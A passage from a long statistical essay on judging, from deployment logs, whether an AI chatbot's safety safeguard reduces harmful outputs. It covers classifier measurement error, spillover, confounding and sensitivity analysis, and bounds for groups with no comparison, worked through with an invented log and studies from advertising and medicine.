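Suppose the safeguard doesn't change the rate of harm, so 8% of conversations are harmful with or without it. The classifier has no false positives and catches 90% of the harm in unguarded conversations, so the measured rate there is 7.2%. The safer model's harmful answers are subtler, such as vague encouragement instead of explicit instructions, and the classifier catches only 45% of them. Measured harm then falls to 3.6%. Even if the safeguard raised true harm to 10%, measured harm would be only 4.5%.

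Write $Y^*$ for the recorded outcome. The diagram has the arrow $Y \to Y^*$, as it should, but also $A \to Y^*$, because the safeguard affects which harm gets recorded. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, call such errors differential. Errors that are the same in both groups are less dangerous. If $q_1$ is the recall and $q_0$ is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier correctly passes, a true rate $\theta$ gives a measured rate of

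$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same in both groups, the measured difference is $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ times the true difference. An imperfect classifier that is better than chance will therefore shrink the measured effect but not reverse it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this equation for the true rate:

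$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}.$$

People label a sample of outputs to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works if the sample has a different mix of good and bad outputs, provided the classifier's error rates are the same. But a safeguard that changes the form of the harm changes those rates. If the labels came from before the safeguard, the correction would divide 3.6% by 90% and get 4%, which is half the true rate.

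Another common correction adds the average gap between human labels and the classifier's verdicts. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *OTROPE* that when the labels come from an older system, this correction is unbiased only if the average gap is the same for the new system. In the example, the old gap of 0.8 percentage points would raise 3.6% to only 4.4%. *OTROPE* proposes giving more weight to old labelled answers that resemble the new ones, but this can't help much if the older system never produced the subtler kind of harm.

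Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the problem when one language model judged two others' answers to biology questions. The quantity $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In these tests, applying one set of error rates to both models could lead to the conclusion, with high statistical confidence, that the better model was worse. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each system.

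The repair is to have people label a fresh sample of both guarded and unguarded conversations. How they choose the sample also matters. Suppose they grade 1,000 random guarded conversations and find 80 harmful ones, of which the classifier caught 36. Its recall is then 45%, give or take 11 points, and the corrected harm rate is between about 6.4% and 10.6%. The human labels alone would give 6.3% to 9.7%, so using the classifier this way adds no precision. Grading 1,000 conversations that the classifier had passed would work better. They would show that it misses harm in about 4.4% of all guarded conversations. Adding the 3.6% it catches gives a total of about 8%, with a range of about 6.7% to 9.3%.

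A company can also mismeasure harm by using one classifier both to trigger the safeguard and to score the result. If a filter blocks every answer the classifier flags, the classifier will flag none of the remaining answers, so the measured harm rate will be zero whatever the classifier's recall. If the true harm rate is 8% before filtering, the filter leaves a rate of 0.8% with a recall of 90%, and 4.4% with a recall of 45%. The classifier's mistakes, $E$, affect both what gets blocked and what counts as harmful, so the diagram contains $B \leftarrow E \to Y^*$. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls errors in two variables correlated if they share a cause in this way.

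A second classifier helps only if it makes different errors from the first, and language models may share some errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models labelling online comments treated direct address itself as a sign of toxicity, even where no human rater saw anything toxic. If a safer model addressed users more directly, a judge with this bias might overcount the harm in its answers.

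Human graders should not know which conversations were guarded. They also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with them therefore measures its agreement with them, not its accuracy. If the graders' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the analyst can correct for the graders' mistakes as well.

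### Users who try again elsewhere

A user who doesn't get what they want from a guarded conversation may rephrase the request, open another chat, move to a product without the safeguard or leave. For a user with two conversations, the diagram then needs the arrow $A_1 \to Y_2$ as well as $A_1 \to Y_1$ and $A_2 \to Y_2$.

This violates the non-interference condition from the first section, and Ogburn and VanderWeele explain that it leaves $Y^0$ without a clear meaning. The second conversation has a potential outcome for each combination of statuses, $Y_2^{(a_1, a_2)}$. The spillover onto an unguarded second conversation is

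$$E[Y_2^{(1,0)}] - E[Y_2^{(0,0)}].$$

Spillover can make a safeguard look more effective than it is by moving harm into the comparison group. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 unguarded conversations were second attempts by users whom the safeguard had stopped, and 145 of these were harmful. The other 3,500 had 175 harmful outputs, a rate of 5%. Without the safeguard, the second attempts would not have happened, and the remaining 19,500 conversations would have had about 975 harmful outputs at that rate. The log contains 960, so the safeguard prevented about 15. Comparing the 4% rate in guarded conversations with the 8% rate in unguarded ones would suggest that it prevented 640.

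If the effects stay within one user's conversations, the analyst can treat the user as the unit and count harm across all of that user's chats. This requires an identifier that links a person's conversations across the company's products. The conditions for identification then apply to combinations of safeguard statuses across a user's conversations, so the log must contain comparable users with each combination the analyst wants to compare. Treating the user as the unit is not enough if users pass harmful answers on to each other.

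The logs also have a gap when users leave. If the riskiest users stop using a guarded product, its later conversations will look safer simply because different people are having them. The company should follow everyone who was using the product at the start and record when they stop.

A company's logs don't show what happens on other companies' products. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can hide. It studies US state age verification laws for adult websites, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites because users masked their location, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and only 10 disappeared.

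If a restricted site recorded only its visitors' apparent locations, nearly all of its 50 hours would seem to disappear from the affected states. The 30 hours from masked locations would seem to come from elsewhere, possibly from the states an analyst was using for comparison. The panel avoids this problem because it records where each person lives.

Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Age verification and public adaptation*, found a similar pattern in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, while searches for one that didn't comply were up 48.1%. The two percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the overall change.

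Chatbot users may well behave differently from visitors to adult websites, and the panel included only adults and missed private browsing. But a company would need a similar record of the same people's activity across products to know whether its safeguard reduces harm overall, not just on its own product.

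## How far can unrecorded differences distort the estimate?

An estimate can be wrong even when the log has good overlap and complete records. The 20,000 sensitive conversations with adults include plenty of guarded and unguarded ones, and we can suppose that the company kept them all and had people grade every output. Harmful outputs occurred in 4% of the guarded conversations and 8% of the unguarded ones. To conclude that the safeguard halves the rate of harmful outputs, we still have to assume exchangeability, which here means that both sets would have had the same rate without the safeguard.

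Suppose instead that the safeguard has no effect. With or without it, users with harmful intent get harmful outputs 14% of the time and other users 2% of the time. Users with harmful intent tend to disguise their requests, so the detector misses many of those requests. These users account for half of the unguarded conversations but one-sixth of the guarded ones.

| User's intent | Guarded | Harmful | Unguarded | Harmful |
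|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,667 | 373 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Other | 13,333 | 267 | 2,000 | 40 |
| All | 16,000 | 640 (4%) | 4,000 | 320 (8%) |

The log contains only the bottom row, and all of the apparent halving is due to intent. No overlap check would reveal this, because both kinds of user have guarded and unguarded conversations.

The error could also go the other way. If the detector is good at spotting harmful intent, users with that intent might account for half of the guarded conversations and one-sixth of the unguarded ones. Suppose their conversations are still seven times as likely as others to turn harmful. To produce the 8% rate in unguarded conversations, the rates without the safeguard would have to be 28% for these users and 4% for everyone else. Without the safeguard, 16% of the guarded conversations would then have turned harmful, so the safeguard would be preventing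 three-quarters of the harm. The bottom row would be the same.

### How strong would the hidden difference have to be?

Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for cases like this. The analyst works out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether a confounder that strong is likely.

Two numbers describe the strength of a yes-or-no confounder such as harmful intent. One is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other, $r_A$. The other is how many times it multiplies the risk of harm, $r_Y$. In the first example, $r_A$ is 3 (one-half divided by one-sixth) and $r_Y$ is 7. A confounder can distort the risk ratio by at most

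$$B = \frac{r_A\, r_Y}{r_A + r_Y - 1}.$$

For 3 and 7, the maximum distortion is 2.33. The distortion in the example is only 2, because reaching the maximum would require every unguarded conversation to come from a user with harmful intent.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a one-number summary called the E-value. It is the strength a confounder would need if $r_A$ and $r_Y$ were equal. For a protective effect, we first invert the risk ratio, so a halving becomes 2. Setting $r_A = r_Y = E$ and $B = RR$ gives

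$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)} = 2 + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.41.$$

So if harmful intent were less than 3.41 times as common in unguarded conversations, and also multiplied the risk of harm by less than 3.41, it could not explain the whole halving. One of the two numbers can be below 3.41 if the other is high enough, as in the example, where one is only 3. With $r_Y$ at 7, an $r_A$ of 2.4 could be enough, but explaining the whole halving always requires both numbers to be at least 2.

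A confounder too weak to explain away the whole result could still exaggerate the safeguard's effect. If the safeguard cuts harm by only a fifth, a confounder with both numbers at 2.58 could make the reduction look like a half. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. The 95% interval for the inverted ratio runs from 1.76 to 2.28, and the E-value for the lower end is 2.91.

In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object mainly that the E-value is only the effect size on another scale, so it can't show whether a strong confounder exists, and that people may use it in place of careful thought about confounding because it is so easy to calculate. For example, in the invented log, the safeguard also halves the rate in everyday conversations with adults, where the conversations to guard were chosen at random during the rollout. The E-value is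 3.41 there too, although confounding is far less of a worry.

VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding replied in the same year that the E-value was always meant to be judged in context, including what analysts have already adjusted for. In the invented log, the E-value of 3.41 looks small compared with the figures for topic. Among adults, sensitive topics are about 11 times as common in guarded conversations as in unguarded ones, and without the safeguard they make harm 20 times as likely. An unrecorded confounder much weaker than topic could therefore explain the halving.

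### Facebook's advertising trials

AI companies might expect less trouble with hidden confounders than hospitals, because their own software assigns the safeguard. Rafieian considers adjustment more credible on digital platforms for this reason, even if the analyst has only the algorithm's inputs and has to learn the assignment rule from them.

Facebook's advertising data provide a good test, because the company has run many campaigns as randomised trials. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 of these trials from 2015. In each trial, a randomly chosen control group never saw the ad. Users in the test group could see it, but many did not, because exposure depended on how often they visited Facebook and which ads won the automatic auctions for space on their screens.

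The researchers first measured each ad's effect from the trial. They then set the control group aside and compared the test-group users who had seen the ad with those who had not, as an analyst without a trial would have to. They adjusted for age, gender, activity on Facebook, neighbourhood census data and a composite score built from Facebook's own data. Overlap was good, and matching made the two groups nearly identical on the recorded characteristics.

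In half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The table shows four campaigns, with the estimated percentage increase in purchases among people who saw the ad.

| Campaign | Randomised trial | Unadjusted comparison | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 316% | 99% |
| 1 | 30% | 217% | 94% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,724% |
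| 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −13% |

Adjustment improved the estimate in all four campaigns, but in campaign 15 it overcorrected and made a slightly helpful ad look harmful. We therefore can't assume that the true effect lies further in the direction that adjustment moved the estimate.

Because Gordon and colleagues knew the right answers, they could calculate how informative a missing variable would have to be to correct each estimate. It would have to be as informative as the census data for campaign 4, and as informative as the composite score for campaign 1. For campaign 9, it would need five to ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded variables together.

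Campaign 9 also shows that an estimate can have a large E-value and still be badly biased. Its adjusted risk ratio is about 18, which gives an E-value of 36. Most analysts would consider that very strong evidence of an effect, but nearly all of the estimated effect was bias. They could have suspected this from the context. Only 6.6% of the test group saw the ad, and before adjustment it appeared to make them about 42 times as likely to buy, which suggests extremely selective targeting.

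More data and better methods did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 features per user, including Facebook's predictions of how likely the user was to respond. Their best method was double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and who responds. The table gives the median increase for each type of outcome.

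| Outcome | Randomised trials | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

About four-fifths of the time, the method came closer to the trial result than the unadjusted comparison did. But it still differed from the trial result by more than chance would explain in about three-quarters of cases.

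Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook's software chose ads auction by auction, using predictions that it kept updating, but the researchers had most features only as recorded before the campaign. To model the choice properly, they would have needed the information available to the system at each auction, which platforms rarely store because of the cost.

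Overlap did not indicate whether the estimates were confounded. The researchers argue that overlap held because who sees an ad depends partly on chance, such as when people log in and how far they scroll. But people who log in more are also more active elsewhere online and more likely to buy, so the same variation that creates overlap can also cause confounding.

Rafieian's argument holds only if the company stores what its system used at the moment of each decision. That may be easier for a chatbot than for an ad auction, because a detector often uses little beyond the conversation, and the company can save its score and version with every message. The argument fails when users affect whether they are guarded in ways the log doesn't record, such as by moving to an unguarded product. And if the stored inputs fully determine who is guarded, there is no overlap, because guarded and unguarded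 users never have the same inputs.

### Drug trials repeated with insurance records

Results from medicine are more encouraging. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims, as part of a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. They copied each trial's design as closely as the records allowed, registered the plan in advance and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

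The correlation between the trials' results and the observational estimates was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although they drew this distinction after seeing the results. They had also chosen trials for which the records included the main confounders, so a typical observational study should match trial results less closely.

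Adjustment brought the estimate from insurance data close to the trial result in one of the diabetes comparisons, but not in another. In LEADER, the drug reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events to 0.87 times the rate with a placebo. The raw insurance data gave 0.57, and adjustment moved this to 0.82. In SAVOR-TIMI, the drug made no difference (1.00). Adjustment moved the raw estimate from 0.65 to only 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.86.

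The insurance data for SAVOR-TIMI had no placebo group, so the researchers used patients on a much cheaper class of drug instead. They expected some confounding from income and social circumstances, which claims record poorly. The E-value for the estimated ratio of 0.81 is about 1.8, so a fairly modest unrecorded difference could have produced the false benefit.

The choice of comparison group may help explain why drug studies did better than advertising studies. In 21 of the 32 trials, both groups took an active drug, so the patients in the insurance data had all been candidates for treatment. Similarly, a company may learn more from comparing two filters it uses on similar conversations than from comparing a filter with no filter.

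A broader review found weaker agreement. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. On average, the emulations' risk ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, so there was little overall bias. But only 59% of the emulations came within 20% of the trial's result. A company judging one safeguard has only one estimate, so it can't rely on errors cancelling out across many.

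Researchers also nearly always knew the trial's result before they emulated it, which could have influenced what they did or published. The review cites an earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues, which examined observational research published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, the observational research substantially overestimated the benefit of treatment, and its mortality ratios differed from the trials' by a factor of 1.31 on average.

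### Checking comparisons with a known answer

A company without a trial can look for hidden confounding by running its analysis where it knows the safeguard has no effect. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. The Finnish study of flu vaccination used one by comparing hospital admissions in summer, when almost no flu was circulating.

Harm rates from before the safeguard launched can serve the same purpose. The company runs the detector on stored sensitive adult conversations from the month before launch to see which ones it would have guarded. The three explanations of the invented log predict different results.

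| Explanation | Would have been guarded | Would not have been guarded |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding; the safeguard halves harm | 8% | 8% |
| The safeguard does nothing | 4% | 8% |
| The safeguard prevents three-quarters of harm | 16% | 8% |

After launch, all three produce 4% and 8%. The check distinguishes them only if users behaved the same way before and after launch. If users with harmful intent started disguising their requests because of the safeguard, the detector would have caught their undisguised requests before launch, and the check would miss the confounding that came later.

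The company can also check for unrecorded differences using a topic that the safeguard cannot affect. Suppose the safeguard never acts on requests for malware. The company can then compare malware conversations between users whose sensitive conversations were guarded and users whose were not. A higher rate of harmful malware answers in the second group would suggest that these users are more determined to get harmful outputs in general. Equal rates would be only partly reassuring, because someone who wants help with self-harm may have no interest in malware. The check also fails if users blocked on a sensitive topic turn to malware instead.

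RCT-DUPLICATE gives some evidence of how well such checks work. Wang and Schneeweiss tested 35 control outcomes, some that the drug should not affect and others where its effect was already known, and 83% of the results were as expected. Five of the six emulations with an unexpected result still agreed well with their trials. Of the six emulations that differed from their trials by more than chance would explain, five had passed their control tests.

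Some of those five may have had little confounding to detect. In three of the trials, patients had to stop their existing treatment when they joined. The insurance data could not reproduce this, so each trial and its insurance-data counterpart measured different effects. SAVOR-TIMI also passed, although the researchers expected confounding from income. Its control outcome was severe low blood sugar, which the drug was known to cause less often than the comparison drugs. The data clearly showed that difference, but it could not indicate whether patients who got the more expensive drug already had a lower risk of heart disease.

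## What can be concluded about groups with no comparison?

In the invented log, the company applied the safeguard to all 10,000 sensitive teen conversations, so the log can't show how many would have been harmful without the safeguard. An analyst can leave these conversations out, ask a question that doesn't need the missing number, work out the range the number must lie in, or estimate it with a model. These approaches give different results, mostly because the analyst is answering a different question with each.

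### Leaving the group out

Standardising over the other 90,000 conversations gives a fall of 1.04 percentage points in the harmful-output rate. This estimate is sound for those conversations, but it does not measure the effect in the sensitive teen ones.

Trimming means leaving out cases based on their propensity scores. Ghosh (2018), in *Relaxed covariate overlap and margin-based causal effect estimation*, describes a rule by Crump and colleagues that keeps only cases with scores between $c$ and $1 - c$. A higher $c$ leaves fewer cases, which increases the estimate's variance, but it also removes the cases where a few observations stand in for many, which reduces the variance. The rule picks the $c$ that best balances these two effects.

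The most precise estimate may be for a different population from the one of interest. In the invented log, setting $c$ to 0.05 removes only the sensitive teen conversations. Setting it to 0.15 also removes the 60,000 everyday adult conversations, because the company guarded only a tenth of them, and the estimated fall grows from 1.04 to 2.73 points.

With only four groups, we can say which ones are left, but with hundreds of features it is hard to picture which conversations have "scores between 0.05 and 0.95". Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) add in *Incremental causal effects* that if the analyst has to estimate the scores, the population being studied depends on the sample. Ghosh accepts this and points out that the same is true of matching, a popular method, because it drops cases that have no match.

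Trimming works well when nobody would act on the missing comparison. Suppose researchers want to know whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, affects the recurrence of colon cancer in patients with diabetes. Doctors avoid metformin in patients with severe kidney disease, so those patients are a structural gap. Leaving them out loses little useful information because no doctor would prescribe them the drug anyway. But if the records included only a few patients under 40, and all of them happened to take metformin, trimming would remove people whose doctors still need to decide whether to prescribe it. More records or a cautious model would serve those patients better.

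The sensitive teen conversations are a structural gap too, but the company still needs to know whether the safeguard is helping these users.

Bonvini and colleagues describe how to keep everyone in the population by comparing two plans that differ only where both options occur. Guarding every conversation, instead of only the sensitive teen ones, prevents the same 940 harmful conversations as before, but now out of 100,000, so the rate of harmful conversations falls by 0.94 percentage points.

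### Overlap weights

Trimming either keeps a group or drops it. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) proposes a gradual version, overlap weights, which weight each case by its probability of being in the opposite group. A guarded conversation with propensity score $e$ gets the weight $1 - e$, and an unguarded one gets $e$.

| Group | Guarded, weighted | Unguarded, weighted | Fall in harm |
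|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, adult | 6,000 × 0.9 = 5,400 | 54,000 × 0.1 = 5,400 | 0.2 points |
| Everyday, teen | 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 | 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 | 0.2 points |
| Sensitive, adult | 16,000 × 0.2 = 3,200 | 4,000 × 0.8 = 3,200 | 4 points |
| Sensitive, teen | 10,000 × 0 = 0 | 0 | unknown |

After weighting, the guarded and unguarded groups have the same mix of conversations, and the average fall is 1.30 points. The linear regression in the third section gave the same figure because it implicitly uses these weights. No weight can exceed 1, so no conversation dominates the result. Li and colleagues show that in large samples these weights give the lowest variance of any in their class.

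The estimate of 1.30 points applies to a population weighted towards groups that the company splits evenly. In medicine, that population can be of interest because it consists largely of patients for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment. In a deployment log, an even split may only reflect how far a rollout has got. If the company had guarded half of the everyday adult conversations instead of a tenth, their weight would rise from 5,400 to 15,000 and the estimate would drop to 0.79 points, even though the safeguard and users were the same. A company that tracked this estimate through a rollout could wrongly think that its safeguard was getting worse.

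### Small shifts in who is guarded

The third section considered doubling every group's odds of being guarded. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, gives the general version, which multiplies the odds by some number $\delta$. A propensity score of $\pi$ would become

$$q = \frac{\delta \pi}{\delta \pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

With $\delta = 1.5$, a 5% chance becomes 7.3%, a 25% chance becomes 33% and a 50% chance becomes 60%. A score of 0 or 1 does not change for any $\delta$. Doubling the odds ($\delta = 2$) gives one point on the curve obtained by varying $\delta$.

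| Odds of being guarded multiplied by | Harmful conversations out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,148 |
| 0.5 | 1,834 |
| 1 (present rule) | 1,718 |
| 2 | 1,634 |
| 10 | 1,518 |

As $\delta$ grows, the number approaches 1,440, the result of guarding everything. As $\delta$ shrinks, it approaches 2,380, the result of guarding only the sensitive teen conversations.

The method is especially useful when the safeguard can switch on or off at every message, because it still produces a single curve however many messages there are. Ten messages allow 1,024 on-off sequences, and Kennedy calculates that even a randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 participants to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of them.

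Kennedy calls these effects "more descriptive than prescriptive". That fits the chatbot, because companies rarely have a control that multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Lowering a detector's threshold mainly affects conversations just below the old one. Bonvini and colleagues give a more natural example, in which people on probation may attend mental health services and a transport subsidy would make attendance more likely. Courts require some of them to attend. The subsidy wouldn't change that, and the estimate wouldn't show whether the services help them.

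### Worst-case bounds

The missing rate must lie between 0% and 100%. If no conversations were guarded, there would be the 1,880 harmful conversations already calculated for the other three groups, plus between 0 and 10,000 among sensitive teen conversations, for an overall rate between 1.88% and 11.88%. Guarding every conversation would give a rate of 1.44%, so the safeguard lowers the overall rate by between 0.44 and 10.44 percentage points.

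We don't know whether the safeguard helps or harms in sensitive teen conversations. With it on, 5% of them were harmful, so its effect on that rate could be anything from a fall of 95 points to a rise of 5. But we know that it helps overall. In the worst case, none of these conversations would have been harmful without the safeguard, and it caused all 500 of the harmful ones. It would still have prevented 940 harmful conversations elsewhere, for a net reduction of 440. Chance adds an error of about 0.2 points either way, so even the smallest plausible fall in the overall rate is above zero.

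The log can't identify the effect of switching the safeguard off for the 37,000 conversations it now covers, but the same reasoning gives a lower bound. Harmful conversations would rise from 1,162 to at least 1,324. This bound may be enough for a company deciding whether to keep the safeguard for all of these conversations or for none.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, give the general formula. If $\psi$ is the effect calculated with every missing rate set to zero, the true average effect lies between

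$$\psi - P(\pi = 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \psi + P(\pi = 0).$$

Here $\psi$ is 1.44% minus 1.88%, or −0.44 points. The groups that the company always guards contain 10% of conversations, and there is no group that it never guards, so the bounds are −10.44 and −0.44 points. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of conversations in groups with no comparison, so the bounds are close together when that share is small.

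Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat very uneven groups as if they had no comparison. Treating a group of 100 conversations this way would widen the bounds by only 0.1 points, which may be less than the noise from a few heavily weighted conversations. Trying many cut-offs and reporting the narrowest interval would normally overstate the precision, so the method widens every interval to allow for the search. With 162 combinations of settings, the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors grew to only about 2.1.

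These bounds still assume exchangeability in the other three groups. Without that assumption, we would need the older bounds of Charles Manski and James Robins, which set every unobserved potential outcome first to its best possible value and then to its worst. For the invented log, they run from a fall of 36.4 points to a rise of 63.6. For any yes-or-no outcome, they are 100 points wide and include zero. Even a partial failure of exchangeability matters. If hidden differences in intent explained all of the apparent benefit for sensitive adult conversations, the safeguard would have prevented only 140 harmful conversations outside the empty cell, and the worst case would be an overall rise of 0.36 points.

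### What does each extra assumption buy?

The range narrows if we know something about the safeguard or the users. Suppose first that the safeguard never adds harm. Then at least 5% of the sensitive teen conversations would have been harmful without it, and the smallest possible overall fall rises from 0.44 to 0.94 points. This result only requires that the safeguard not increase harm in this group on average, so it still holds if the safer model handled a few conversations badly but prevented at least as many harmful ones.

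| Assumption about sensitive teen conversations | Rate without the safeguard | Overall fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.44 to 10.44 points |
| The safeguard never adds harm | 5% to 100% | 0.94 to 10.44 points |
| Unguarded teens would fare no better than unguarded adults | 8% to 100% | 1.24 to 10.44 points |
| The safeguard halves harm, as in the other groups | 10% | 1.44 points |

None of the assumptions about direction lowers the upper limit. Lowering it would require an argument that a rate near 100% is absurd. This is easy to believe when no group in the log exceeds 8%, but we can't determine the highest plausible rate from the log.

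Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, draw it by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Let $\mu(x)$ be the expected outcome for cases with features $x$, and let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two sets of features. If the outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every comparable case $x'$ limits what can happen in the gap:

$$\mu(x') - L\,d(x, x') \le \mu(x) \le \mu(x') + L\,d(x, x').$$

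The analyst takes the tightest of these limits. Suppose the log also recorded age, unguarded sensitive conversations had a harmful-output rate of 8% at every adult age, and the teen conversations were spread evenly over ages 13 to 17. If the rate can change by at most 1 point per year of age, the rate is between 7% and 9% at 17 and between 3% and 13% at 13. The average for teenagers is then between 5% and 11%, and the overall fall is between 0.94 and 1.54 points. Allowing 2 points per year widens the range for the overall fall to between 0.68 and 1.84 points.

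Both ranges are far narrower than the worst-case bounds, but they depend on $L$. Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values, and the data can sometimes rule out the smallest. They turned a dataset of yeast proteins into an artificial log in which a policy guessed each protein's class but never made guesses to which it assigned a low probability. With 10,000 observations, an $L$ of 1 or 2 usually conflicted with the outcomes in the log, while values from 3 to 5 gave intervals that contained the right answer at least 96% of the time. An $L$ of 5 is a very weak assumption, though, because the results for one protein would then place no limit on the results for another that differed by 0.2 on a single feature scaled from 0 to 1.

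The data can test smoothness only where there are comparisons. If the default model follows different instructions on teen accounts, harm could jump at the 18th birthday, and no amount of data on adults would reveal it.

### Filling the gap with a model

Bounds may be too wide to be useful, so analysts often extrapolate from the groups they can compare. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, a study of kidney patients, uses G-estimation. This method can estimate a treatment's effect in groups with no comparison by assuming that the effect doesn't depend on patients' other characteristics.

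The meaning of "the same effect" depends on the scale. The safeguard lowers the harm rate by 0.2 percentage points in everyday conversations and by 4 points in sensitive adult ones, so the difference is clearly not constant. The ratio is constant across the three groups with a comparison, where the safeguard halves the rate. If it also halves the rate in sensitive teenage conversations, the missing unguarded rate is 10%. But teenagers and adults have the same 0.4% rate in unguarded everyday conversations. If their rates also match in unguarded sensitive conversations, the missing rate is 8%, and the safeguard reduces harm among these teenagers by three-eighths instead of half. Both assumptions fit all seven observed rates exactly, so choosing between them requires knowledge of teenagers and of the two AI models.

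Flexible machine learning methods have the same problem. Zivich and colleagues consider using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate propensity scores in their small dataset with one empty cell. If each final branch must contain at least ten people, the forest gives the empty cell a score similar to that from a simple regression. If the minimum is five, the forest can estimate a zero probability of going without the action in that cell, and the weighting formula then divides by zero. A software setting can therefore affect whether the analyst notices the gap.

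A better model can at least report more uncertainty for groups with no comparison. *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap* (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018) studies whether living near natural gas compressor stations raises deaths from thyroid cancer and leukaemia, using data from 978 counties in the American Midwest. For some kinds of county, nearly all were exposed or nearly all were unexposed. The paper uses a flexible tree-based model to estimate effects where there were both exposed and unexposed counties, then fits a smooth curve to those estimates and extends it to the other counties, with uncertainty that grows there.

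Their method assumes that every county could have had a station or gone without one, and that the gaps arose by chance. The sensitive teen conversations don't meet that condition. Extending a trend into the cell may still give a reasonable guess, but the wider interval covers only the uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the company singled out these conversations because they behave differently.

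### Policies that the log never tried

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they use logs to choose a better decision rule, or policy. They use a log from one policy to evaluate another, which they call off-policy evaluation. If the policy that produced the log never takes some action in some context, the log has deficient support. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the standard weighting method then silently counts the missing outcomes as zero.

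For a policy of guarding nothing in the invented log, the method adds up the weighted harmful conversations and divides by 100,000, which gives a harm rate of 1.88%. If the analyst counts harmless conversations instead, the weighted total is 88,120, which implies a harm rate of 11.88%. These rates are the two ends of the worst-case range, and which one the method gives depends only on which outcome the analyst counts. Sachdeva and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments, where the method did much worse after they changed the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

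They prove that more data won't help. In their example, a method that picks the policy with the best estimate can choose one with a true score of −0.7 over one with −0.1, even with an infinite log, if the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time. They compare three remedies:

- Forbid untried actions. The company would only consider policies that guard every sensitive teen conversation.
- Extrapolate the missing outcomes. A cautious analyst would assume that all 10,000 would be harmful, and a bolder one would use a regression.
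- Limit how often a policy may take untried actions. With a limit of 2%, a policy could leave at most 2,000 of these conversations unguarded, and the error in its estimated harm rate could be at most 2 points.

In tests on image classification and credit card fraud data, forbidding untried actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best ones. Limiting the use of untried actions did well on both datasets. A method that combined weighting with regression also did well, but not when the researchers gave the regression fewer features. They therefore recommend limiting untried actions, especially when the analyst doubts the regression model.

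That advice suits a company looking for a good policy, which can stay close to what it has already tried, but it doesn't help a company find out whether its present safeguard works for teenagers. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that logged data generally can't remove the bias, and propose trying the missing actions live and using the log for the rest. For sensitive teen conversations, that would mean withholding the safeguard from some teenagers who bring up topics such as self-harm, which a company may well refuse to do.

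### When another variable can fill the gap

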